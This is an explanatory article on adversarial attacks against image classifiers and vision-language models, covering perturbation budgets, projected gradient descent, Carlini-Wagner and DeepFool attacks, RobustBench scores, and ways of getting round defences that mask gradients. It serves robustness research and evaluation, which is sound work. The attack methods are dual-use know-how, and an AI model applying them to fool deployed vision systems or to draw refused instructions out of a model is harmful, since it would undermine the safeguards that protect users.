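# Bounded and Unbounded Adversarial Attacks on Image Models, and Why Tests of Generated Output Often Set No Bound

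## Adversarial images, perturbation budgets and kinds of attacker

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has built to make a machine-learning model misbehave. A bounded attack starts from a given image, often an ordinary photograph, and must stay within a set distance of it, called the budget or epsilon. An unbounded attack has no budget, so the attacker may submit any image that a file can hold, including one that looks like coloured static. Most of the research developed around bounded attacks on image classifiers, which pick one label for each picture. Newer tests often target models that write text about a picture, and many of these tests set no budget.

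The idea of adversarial images goes back to a 2013 finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They made a small change to the pixels of an image that a state-of-the-art classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier gave it a different label (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*). The two images typically look the same to a person. The change has to be chosen deliberately, because random noise causes far fewer errors even when it is much larger. This is why people had used these classifiers for years without noticing the problem.

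### What a budget measures

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Many papers divide these numbers by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of "8" in one paper is therefore usually the same as a budget of "8/255" in another.

Researchers measure how far an altered image is from the original with a norm, which summarises the changes to all the pixel values as one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change made to any single pixel value. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a value of 120 on the 0 to 255 scale can become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can only become 0 to 11 because values can't go below 0. The limit applies to each value separately, so every value in the image can change by the full amount at once.

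The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and permits a different set of images than the L-infinity norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attack, uses both norms on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pictures in ten classes. Its L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale. An attacker could use the whole budget on one of an image's 3,072 values and move that value by half its range, which an L-infinity budget of 8/255 forbids. If the attacker spreads the same budget evenly, each value moves by only about 2.3 steps out of 255.

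A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 values. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the L2 distance is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12.2. The number of different images within this limit is at most 17 to the power of 150,528.

| L-infinity budget | Choices per value (at most) | Greatest L2 distance | Images available (at most, roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|
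| 4/255 | 9 | 6.1 | 10^144,000 |
| 8/255 | 17 | 12.2 | 10^185,000 |
| 16/255 | 33 | 24.3 | 10^229,000 |
| None | 256 | 388 | 10^362,507 |

Only about one in 10^177,000 possible images is within 8/255 of a given photograph, but there are still far too many to try them all. Attackers therefore search among them, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the model's error, returning to the permitted set after each step.

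*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why such a search succeeds, which size alone doesn't explain. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises each value with a positive weight by epsilon and lowers each value with a negative weight by epsilon. The sum then grows by epsilon × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. For the 224 by 224 image at 8/255, that is about 4,700 times m. If the increases and decreases were random, they would mostly cancel, and the typical change in the sum would be about 12 times m (with weights of equal size). The attacker's change therefore shifts the sum nearly 400 times as much as a typical random one, although both change each pixel value by the same amount.

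Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they are close enough to linear for the argument to apply. They tested this with an attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images at a budget of 0.25.

### Where 8/255, 4/255 and 16/255 came from

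Writing about adversarial images often uses the same three perturbation budgets. These budgets have a short history, shaped more by convention than by measurement.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used the ceiling of 16 in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). They attacked a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. At the largest budgets, their one-step attack changed the pictures so much that people couldn't recognise them either. They judged by eye that changes of 16 or below looked like "small noise (if perceived at all)", and attacks of that size already caused many errors, so they kept their remaining experiments within that limit.

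Google Brain then ran a public contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers drew the budget for each batch of 100 images at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. Entrants could not inspect the classifiers they had to fool, so their images had to transfer, meaning that they had to work on models they were not optimised against. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the method that won both attack tracks. A later contest kept the range from 4 to 16, and *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes the limit as a way to keep the distortions visually imperceptible.

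The 8/255 limit for CIFAR-10 has a separate origin. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks at this limit in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and RobustBench later adopted it for its leaderboard. Mądry and colleagues treated the L-infinity limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. For MNIST they used 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. Digits tolerate larger changes because each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink. However, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image plain grey, leaving nothing for a classifier to recognize.

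For ImageNet, RobustBench uses a budget of 4/255, whose origin is harder to trace. Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier literature, reasoning that the true label of every image within the budget should stay the same. The budget's purpose in a classifier test is to let the tester count every change in the predicted label as a mistake without asking a person to look at each altered image.

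If the 2016 judgement is right, a change of 16/255 shows on ImageNet photographs as light grain at most, and 4/255 should be harder still to see. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best classifier at 8/255 and showed people the images that fooled it. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so people score only about 90% on this test. The study was small, and it attacked a network trained on adversarial images. Attacks on such networks tend to fool people too. Even so, the 8/255 budget was meant to keep the label fixed, and it seems to fail about one time in ten on CIFAR-10, the benchmark that uses it most.

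*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes the same figure, 8/255, for a different reason. Its experiments found that simple detection programs catch almost all images attacked at that budget, and that detection appears to get easier as resolution rises. This is evidence that a system that checks its inputs could detect such an attack. I would not read it as evidence that people could see the changes, since a program can pick up statistical traces that no person would see.

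The norm can also be large for a change that people barely notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this happens in any of these norms when a picture is shifted sideways by one pixel. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about tiny rotations. A small L-infinity budget therefore excludes many images that people would take for the original.

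### Five limits on an attacker

All of this assumes the attacker cares about staying close to a particular image. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers do. They grouped attackers by the inputs each is allowed to submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| Limit | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image with changes that no person can detect | A stop sign altered invisibly to fool a self-driving car (often cited, but unconvincing) |
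| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | A banned visitor who disguises his face to pass a camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content | An advertisement drawn as an image to get past a spam filter |
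| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Most of the literature on defences addressed the top row, which is the weakest. When they wrote, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case in which an attacker needed the change to be undetectable. The stop sign is not such a case, because an attacker who wants cars to miss it can put a bag over it or knock it down. An attacker may well prefer a change that is harder to see, for deniability or to keep the attack going longer, but will use a visible one if the invisible one fails.

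The row a case belongs in often depends on who else is watching. If no guards are watching the face-recognition camera, the visitor doesn't have to look like a normal person, so the case becomes unconstrained. The boxing fans want the pirate to succeed and will accept an ugly picture as long as they can follow the fight.

A bounded attack with a small L-infinity budget roughly corresponds to the indistinguishable perturbation, and an unbounded attack corresponds to the unconstrained input. No simple norm matches the three rows in between, because each depends on how a person would interpret the image.

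### What the attacker knows

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. The competition report by Kurakin and colleagues splits the black-box case in two. With probing, the attacker can send images to the model, observe its outputs, and use them to train a copy. Without probing, the attacker has to build the image on other models and hope that it transfers to the target. The share of images that transfer can range from a few percent to almost all, depending on the models and the data.

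An attacker's access to the model is independent of the perturbation budget. A white-box attacker may be limited to small perturbations, while a black-box attacker may have no limit, so a test report has to state both the access and the budget.

### From a label to a text

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. In a common design, an image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A further layer converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words, so the model processes the picture like extra words alongside the user's question. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each probability depends on the pixels through ordinary arithmetic, so a white-box attacker can use gradients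 as he would against a classifier, for instance to make a chosen sentence more likely.

Scoring generated text is very different from scoring a classifier's output. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 possible answers, and each test image has one marked as right. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10^90 possible replies of just 20 tokens, and many of them would be acceptable descriptions of the same photograph. A person or a program therefore has to judge whether a reply counts as a success for the attacker. If the attacker wants instructions that the model was trained to refuse to give, the judge can often decide from the text without knowing what the picture was supposed to show.

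## How a bounded attack works and what it measures

A bounded attack on a classifier searches for the most damaging image within the budget. The attacker starts from an image x with correct label y and looks for a nearby image that the classifier f gets wrong. To search by gradient, the attacker needs a number that rises as f gets closer to a mistake. This is usually the cross-entropy loss L, the negative natural logarithm of the probability f gives to y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

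### The steps of projected gradient descent

PGD repeats one update, where x(t) is the image after t steps, α is the step size and ∇L holds the slope of the loss for every pixel value:

x(t+1) = clip( project( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(f(x(t)), y)) ) )

Read from the inside out, the formula gives four operations:

1. Run the current image through the network and compute the loss.
2. Find the slope of the loss for each pixel value. Raise the value by α if the slope is positive and lower it by α if the slope is negative.
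3. Project: if a value is now more than epsilon from its original, move it back to the edge of the permitted range.
4. Clip: if a value is now below 0 or above 255, move it to the nearest valid value.

Step 2 ignores how steep each slope is, which makes sense under an L-infinity budget because every value has its own allowance, and using less of one leaves no more for another. Under an L2 budget the values share a single allowance, so the attacker keeps the relative sizes of the slopes. The method's name includes "descent" although the loss goes up, because the method descends on the negative of the loss.

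The first image x(0) can be the original, but Bartoldson and colleagues describe the more common version, which starts at a random point within the budget. The table shows how two pixel values change on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and slopes chosen for illustration.

| | Original value 120 | Original value 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | 112 to 128 | 0 to 11 |
| Random start | 125 | 1 |
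| Step 1 | Slope positive: 127 | Slope negative: −1, clipped to 0 |
| Step 2 | Slope positive: 129, projected to 128 | Slope negative: −2, clipped to 0 |
| Step 3 | Slope negative: 126 | Slope positive: 2 |

Both slopes change sign at the third step. This can happen because each value's effect depends on the other values in the image, which have also moved. A one-step attack can't adjust to such changes, so it can be much less effective. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a bound of 16/255. A single step of the full 16/255 fooled it on 49.2% of images, while ten steps of 1.6/255 fooled it on 99.6%.

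A run of PGD can still end at an image that is harder for the classifier than those near it but not the hardest within the bound. Testers therefore often run it several times from different random starts. They count the attack on a picture as successful if any run fools the classifier, so extra restarts can lower the classifier's score but never raise it.

Defenders use the same search in adversarial training. They run PGD on each training picture, then adjust the network to label the altered picture correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten PGD steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, which is enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each training step then takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

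### Robust accuracy and the labels behind it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image that the classifier mislabels before any attack also counts as an error.

In a worked example from the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues attack a 2019 network, listed on the leaderboard as Carmon2019Unlabeled, using 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. Under a plain PGD attack at 8/255, the network still classifies 29 of them correctly, a robust accuracy of 58%. A stronger pair of attacks starts from the 46 pictures that the network gets right with no attack. The first changes the answer on 19 of them and the second on one more, which leaves 26 pictures and a robust accuracy of 52%. On the leaderboard, which uses the complete test, the network's robust accuracy is 59.53%. Sampling error can explain the gap, since a sample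 of 50 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

All of these counts rely on labels that people gave the original pictures. Suppose the attacker had no budget limiting the changes and replaced a photograph of a horse with one of a ship. A perfect classifier would output "ship", but the tester would record an error because the label would still be "horse". If the attacker did this with every picture, a perfect classifier would score zero. The score is meaningful only if the altered pictures still match their labels, and a small budget is a simple way to make that likely. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "label propagation" for automatically applying a person's label for one image to all the images close to it, which doesn't extend to images farther away.

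Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassifies about 26% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. Roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their label. If the network's errors include all of those images, about four in ten of its recorded errors are not clearly errors. In one of their examples, AutoAttack alters a picture of a horse until people no longer agree that it shows a horse.

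Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the results of many training runs to predict how robust accuracy grows with larger networks and more data. The curves flatten near 90%, which is about what people score. Reaching that level with present methods would require around 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. A score of 75% is therefore better compared with a ceiling of about 90% than with 100%. The ceiling can vary for the same dataset because it depends on which network the attacker used to build the images.

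### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Two testers who both use "PGD at 8/255" can get different scores for the same network, since one may take more steps or use a better loss. AutoAttack removes most of these choices by using a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail. The set includes improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and another maximises a loss based on the gap between the network's scores for different labels. The second loss helps when a network is so confident that the slope of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. The set also includes a black-box search that needs no gradients.

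RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published networks and ranks the results. Croce and colleagues accept only networks that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation of their own while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make the attacker's search harder without removing the adversarial images. Croce and colleagues also invite attacks designed for a particular network, and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network. In their leaderboard of late 2020, five entries show the defenders' own figure because the defenders' attack was slightly stronger than AutoAttack. The leading network was one of them, listed at 65.87% instead of AutoAttack's 65.88%.

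| Network (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader, October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Leader from March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Leader from 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Between the last two rows, the record rose to 70.69% in 2023 and about 74% in early 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million synthetic pictures. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the present record by changing the network then in first place, at 73.71%, without retraining it. Each layer of a network passes on thousands of intermediate values, and their method replaces any value close to its average over the training set with that average. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the average carry little information about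 the picture but give the attacker something to exploit.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still listed this network first in July 2026. The track then held 98 robust networks, none published after 2024. The lack of newer entries may mean that progress has stalled or that researchers have moved on to other problems, and a leaderboard can't show which.

### Attacks, proofs and faulty tests

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial image that exists. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low, provided that the original labels are still correct for the altered images. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a tester who stopped at the one-step attack would have reported that the classifier withstood about half of the attacks, when it withstood almost none.

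Errors of this kind have repeatedly misled researchers. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. The leaderboard of late 2020 includes four published defences with a robust accuracy below 2%. Finding the worst image within a norm bound is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method always succeeds, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

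A certified guarantee is a proof that no image within the budget changes the classifier's answer. For the simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, the proof takes one line. No change within the budget can move the sum by more than epsilon times the total absolute value of the weights, so the answer cannot change if the sum is farther than that from the decision threshold.

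In a deep network, the same calculation has to be carried through every layer, and the bounds tend to become too loose to be useful. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used a classifier that votes over many noisy copies of the picture. If the majority is large enough, the answer stays the same for any change within a certain L2 distance. This guarantee is statistical because the vote is a sample. RobustBench also accepts networks with proofs. The share of test pictures with a correct and provably stable answer is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and the accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A proof still applies only to its norm and budget. It also relies on the original label, so a classifier can be provably stable in answering "horse" even when the altered image no longer looks like one.

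Without a proof, a tester can at least look for results that make no sense. An attacker with more freedom should never do worse than one with less, because he can always copy the weaker attack. He can ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack, stay within 8/255 when the budget is 16/255, or aim at a particular wrong label when any would do. Gilmer and colleagues call it hardness inversion when a paper reports that the stronger attacker does worse. They found several examples, including a defence with higher accuracy against attackers who would accept any wrong label than against attackers who needed a specific one. Such a result means that the stronger attacker's search failed, perhaps because it got stuck, not that the defence works better against him.

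One common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attack although adversarial images still exist. A tester can look for it by comparing white-box with black-box results, or by removing the budget. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, includes the white-box and black-box comparison, with a gap of 0.15 as the threshold.

Some recent high scores need this kind of check. Amini and colleagues' method passes back a gradient of exactly zero wherever it has replaced a value with the average, so they add it only after training. Part of its 1.57-point gain could come from making adversarial images harder to find rather than reducing their number. AutoAttack's gradient-free search gives some protection against this problem, but such searches are usually weaker than a working gradient attack.

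*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defends CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by finding the caption that matches it best. It reports a robust accuracy on ImageNet of 58.42% at a budget of 1/255, up from 1.15% without a defence. The attacker has full access to the defence but takes only ten PGD steps, and the defence averages its answer over 32 random variations of each picture. RobustBench would not accept a network that behaves randomly, so the figure can't be compared with those on its leaderboard. The figure may hold up, but ten steps is a weak test of a randomized defence.

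### Other budgets and other norms

Robust accuracy can be used to compare two networks under the same attack, norm and budget, but it is a poor guide to how either would perform at a larger budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for small, PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy was 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

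Two methods can rank in the same order at a small bound and a large one, but the gap between them can matter more at the large one. On CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, PGD training scored 23.78% at 8/255 and a one-step method scored 22.68%. A developer might reasonably choose the one-step method because it needs less compute. At 32/255, however, PGD training still scored 4.13%, while the one-step method scored 0.00%.

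A network that scores well under one norm can fail completely under another, or under an attack that no norm bounds. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. They changed only the background around each handwritten digit, without limit. The digits stayed readable, but the network misclassified every one. They also drew a single straight line across the picture at a random angle. This attack needed no knowledge of the network, and half the time it caused an error within six tries. Jordan and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 networks. Networks trained against added noise remained vulnerable to small rotations and distortions, and vice versa.

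Networks trained to be robust within a norm can do worse on ordinary corruptions of an image. In RobustBench's documentation, Croce and colleagues add heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. An ordinary network labels 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained ones label 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog seems to be unrepresentative, because adversarial training helps on average across all the types of corruption in that collection. *Auto-ART* responds to the problem by testing in three norms, with four or five budgets in each. That includes more kinds of change, but a line drawn across a digit would still fall outside the budgets, because it is a large change in most norms.

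### The case against norm budgets, and the case for them

Gilmer and colleagues argue that distance in pixel values, under any norm, is the wrong measure for modeling changes that people can't see. Shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large distance even though the change is hard to see, and images at the same L2 distance from a photograph can range from nearly identical to plainly ruined. An epsilon large enough to allow the shifted image would also allow ruined ones. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for differences, and no formula based on pixels includes those factors.

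They also found no real attacker who needs an invisible change. Besides the stop sign, papers had offered several unconvincing examples. In one, a driver slightly alters his number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. But people can review the photographs, so a spray or some mud that makes the plate unreadable to humans too would work better. In another, a forger alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum. A bank teller who compares the picture of the cheque with the transaction will reverse it, and an ordinary forgery might go unnoticed for longer.

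An attacker may not need to alter a picture. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. According to Bunzel, the leading robust CIFAR-10 network is wrong on 6.4% of them, and the best ordinary classifier on 0.5%. The 98 robust networks are on average 12 percentage points less accurate than that classifier. Part of this gap comes from older designs, but it is still 7.6 points when the comparison is with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

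Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If the best ordinary classifier gets every attacked picture wrong, as the ordinary network on the leaderboard does, the leading robust network makes fewer mistakes overall once attacks within 8/255 exceed about 7% of inputs. Few systems that sort photographs would receive that many, though a filter under constant attack might.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this in the same paper. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. His one-step attack causes an error almost every time on an undefended network, but the images it produces are such a tiny fraction of all possible images that an ordinary test set would almost never reveal such an error.

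Some reasons for bounded tests have nothing to do with security. The original discovery, made without an attacker in mind, was a surprise about how networks behave. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed norm budgets in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the best solutions come from training on the metric and haven't carried over. The fog result and the broken MNIST network support their view. Croce and colleagues, however, list uses for networks with norm-bounded robustness that don't depend on whether anyone would carry out the attack: transfer learning (reusing a network for a new task), explaining a network's decisions and training image generators.

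The critique also weakens high scores much more than low ones. A high robust accuracy at 8/255 shows protection against an attacker who keeps to that limit, and such an attacker may not exist. A low score counts against the network even if real attackers have a larger budget or no limit, because they can submit the same images. In Liu and colleagues' test, the accuracy of the undefended CLIP model fell from 59.69% to 1.15% when no pixel value changed by more than one step out of 255. Changes that small leave hardly any doubt that the labels are still correct, so differences in human perception can't explain the drop.

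## How an unbounded attack works and what it shows about a classifier

An unbounded attack on a classifier can use the same loop as PGD with the projection step taken out. The update becomes:

x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(f(x(t)), y)) )

Clipping still keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255, but nothing else limits the attacker. A tester can get the same attack by keeping the projection and setting the budget to 255, because two valid pixel values can't differ by more than that.

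A budget of 8 kept the pixel value of 120 between 112 and 128. Without a bound, the value can go anywhere from 0 to 255, but in steps of 2 it needs 60 steps to reach 0 and 68 to reach 255. An attack that takes only ten such steps can't move any value by more than 20, so it is effectively bounded at 20/255, even if its author calls it unbounded. The attacker needs at least 128 steps of this size to be able to reach every valid image from any starting image.

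Without a budget, the final image does not have to stay close to the starting image, which can be a photograph, a plain grey square or random noise. Noise has no correct label to move away from, so the attacker picks a target class and lowers the loss for that class instead. Gradient steps from different starting images still usually lead to different final images.

Some attacks keep the pixels valid without clipping. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) gives the usual formula, in which each pixel value on the 0 to 1 scale equals ½(tanh(w) + 1). The attacker adjusts w, which can be any number, and the pixel stays in range. A w of 0 gives 0.5, a w of 2 gives 0.98 and a w of −2 gives 0.02. Pixels near either end of the scale change less as w changes, and at a w of 2 the slope is about a fourteenth of what it is at 0.

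### Attacks that search for the nearest adversarial image

Some attacks set no budget but still try to stay close to the original. They look for the nearest image that fools the classifier, and the tester reports how far away it was. The best-known is the attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). In its L2 version the attacker chooses a target class and minimises

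(squared L2 distance from the original) + c · (margin)

The margin is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target, and it counts as zero once the target leads. While the target trails, the margin term pushes the image towards the target class. Once the target leads, only the distance is left to minimise, so the image moves back towards the original until it is about to lose the target label. Cross-entropy would keep pushing the image towards the target class even then, because it never quite reaches zero.

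The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image stays in its original class, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes searching for the value of c that gives the successful image closest to the original. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can run the attack once for each wrong class and keep the closest result.

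*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) takes a more geometric approach, based on the exact formula for the nearest adversarial image when a classifier is linear and has two classes. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, with weights 3 and 4, and their weighted sum is 10 above the decision threshold. The weight vector has length 5, so the shortest path to the threshold, which runs parallel to that vector, has length 10/5 = 2. The attacker follows this path by lowering the pixel values by 1.2 and 1.6, which reduces the sum by 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. A deep network isn't linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear around the current image, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes.

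Both attacks can miss a closer adversarial image, so the distance they report is at least the true minimum and may be well above it. In two less common norms (the sum of the changes, and the number of changed values), the attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) found adversarial images at distances up to one or two orders of magnitude smaller than earlier attacks had found.

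A list of minimum distances gives more information than a single robust accuracy. Suppose five pictures need L-infinity changes of 2/255, 5/255, 6/255, 11/255 and 40/255. The attack success rate is then 60% at 8/255, 80% at 16/255 and 100% with no bound, all from one set of runs. With PGD, a tester would have to run the attack again at each budget. The median distance is 6/255, but the mean is 12.8/255 because the picture that needs 40/255 raises it.

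### Why every classifier fails without a budget

We learn nothing about the classifier from the 100% at the end of that list, because an attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, like the ship that replaced the horse. He doesn't need gradients, only one photograph that the classifier labels "cat" and one that it labels "dog". He submits the first for every test image whose true label isn't "cat", and the second for every cat. This attack fails only against a classifier that gives every image the same label.

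Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore advise testers to report the distance an unbounded attack needed rather than its success rate. A tester who wants a success rate can choose a threshold and count any adversarial image beyond it as a failed attack, but this reintroduces a bound.

The same problem arises with large budgets below 255. Once the budget is large enough to turn every test image the same plain grey, accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for MNIST in the L2 norm. The median distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so any claim that a defence achieves a median adversarial distance above 9 must be wrong.

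An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog has only exploited the scoring rule. Images that resemble nothing are more interesting. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces images that people can't recognise but that networks assign to a class with at least 99.6% certainty. The fault is the high certainty, because a system that acts only on confident answers would act on these labels. The label itself is hard to call an error, since an ordinary classifier has to choose one of its classes even when none of them fits.

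### How results at different budgets bound one another

Every valid image within 8/255 of a starting image is also within 16/255 of it, and an unbounded attacker may use any of these images. If an image within 8/255 fools the classifier, that same image is available to an attacker with a larger bound or no bound at all. The true worst-case success rate therefore can't fall when the bound is raised or removed.

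A classifier's success on every image within 8/255 doesn't show how it handles images outside that limit. If the attack has no limit, the trick with the two photographs will always make the classifier fail. That failure doesn't refute a defence that claims to hold at 8/255, and Carlini and colleagues insist that anyone trying to break a defence must stay within its stated limits.

| Result at 8/255 for one starting image | At a larger budget | At a smaller budget |
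|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds | The classifier fails | Unknown, unless the image found is closer than 8/255 |
| An attack fails | Unknown | Unknown |
| A proof shows that no permitted image changes the answer | Unknown | The answer is stable |

A larger bound allows every image that a smaller one does only if both are measured from the same starting image. Normally, no image is within both 8/255 of a photograph and 16/255 of random noise, so success in one test implies nothing about the other.

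The two usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. Each allows some perturbations that the other excludes, so a network can do well on one RobustBench track and badly on the other.

A real attack gives only a lower bound on a classifier's true worst-case error, and even a strong attack can fall far short of it. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that PGD and a newer attack gave robust accuracies differing by more than 22% for one adversarially trained MNIST network. An attack's measured success can even fall as its budget grows, which is a case of hardness inversion.

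Combining several attacks picture by picture, as AutoAttack does, gives a better bound than any one of them alone. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends this over the common practice of reporting only the most successful attack. In an extreme case, 100 attacks might each fool the classifier on a different 1% of the pictures. The best single attack then has a success rate of 1%, but the classifier fails on every picture. Because the permitted sets are nested, the tester can also count a success at one budget as a success at every larger budget.

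### A check on the test itself

An unbounded attack on a classifier should reach a 100% success rate, which makes it useful for testing the attack itself. If a tester raises the perturbation budget to the maximum and the success rate stops at 70%, the attack's search has failed, because images that fool the classifier are certain to exist.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this shortfall among five signs of gradient masking. Another sign is that random guessing within the budget finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed. The other three are inversions of the kind Gilmer and colleagues described, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one.

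Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that the ICLR machine-learning conference had accepted for 2018, all of which claimed to withstand a white-box attacker. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to the attack by design. The causes fell into three groups, and each had its own remedy:

| What the defence does | Why the gradient fails | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a step with no usable slope, such as rounding the pixel values | The slope is zero or doesn't exist | Run the step as normal, but compute slopes as if it changed nothing |
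| Transforms the image or the network at random | Each gradient reflects a single random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Runs a long optimisation loop on the image before classifying it | The slope shrinks to nothing or explodes | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the loop |

The new attacks stayed within each defence's stated budget. They reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the papers had combined theirs with adversarial training. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues showed none of the warning signs and kept an accuracy of 47%.

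Rounding shows why the no-budget check can catch such a defence. If the slope is zero for every pixel, PGD leaves the picture unchanged at every step. The success rate is then the same at a budget of 255/255 as at 8/255, and a plot of success against budget is flat.

The tester should start an unbounded attack at the original picture. PGD often starts at a random point within the budget, and with a budget of 255 that point is pure noise. The classifier would probably mislabel most of these noise images, so the attack would appear to work even though its gradients did nothing. An attack can also fall short of full success because its steps are too few or too small to cross the pixel range, which leaves it bounded in practice. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate changes.

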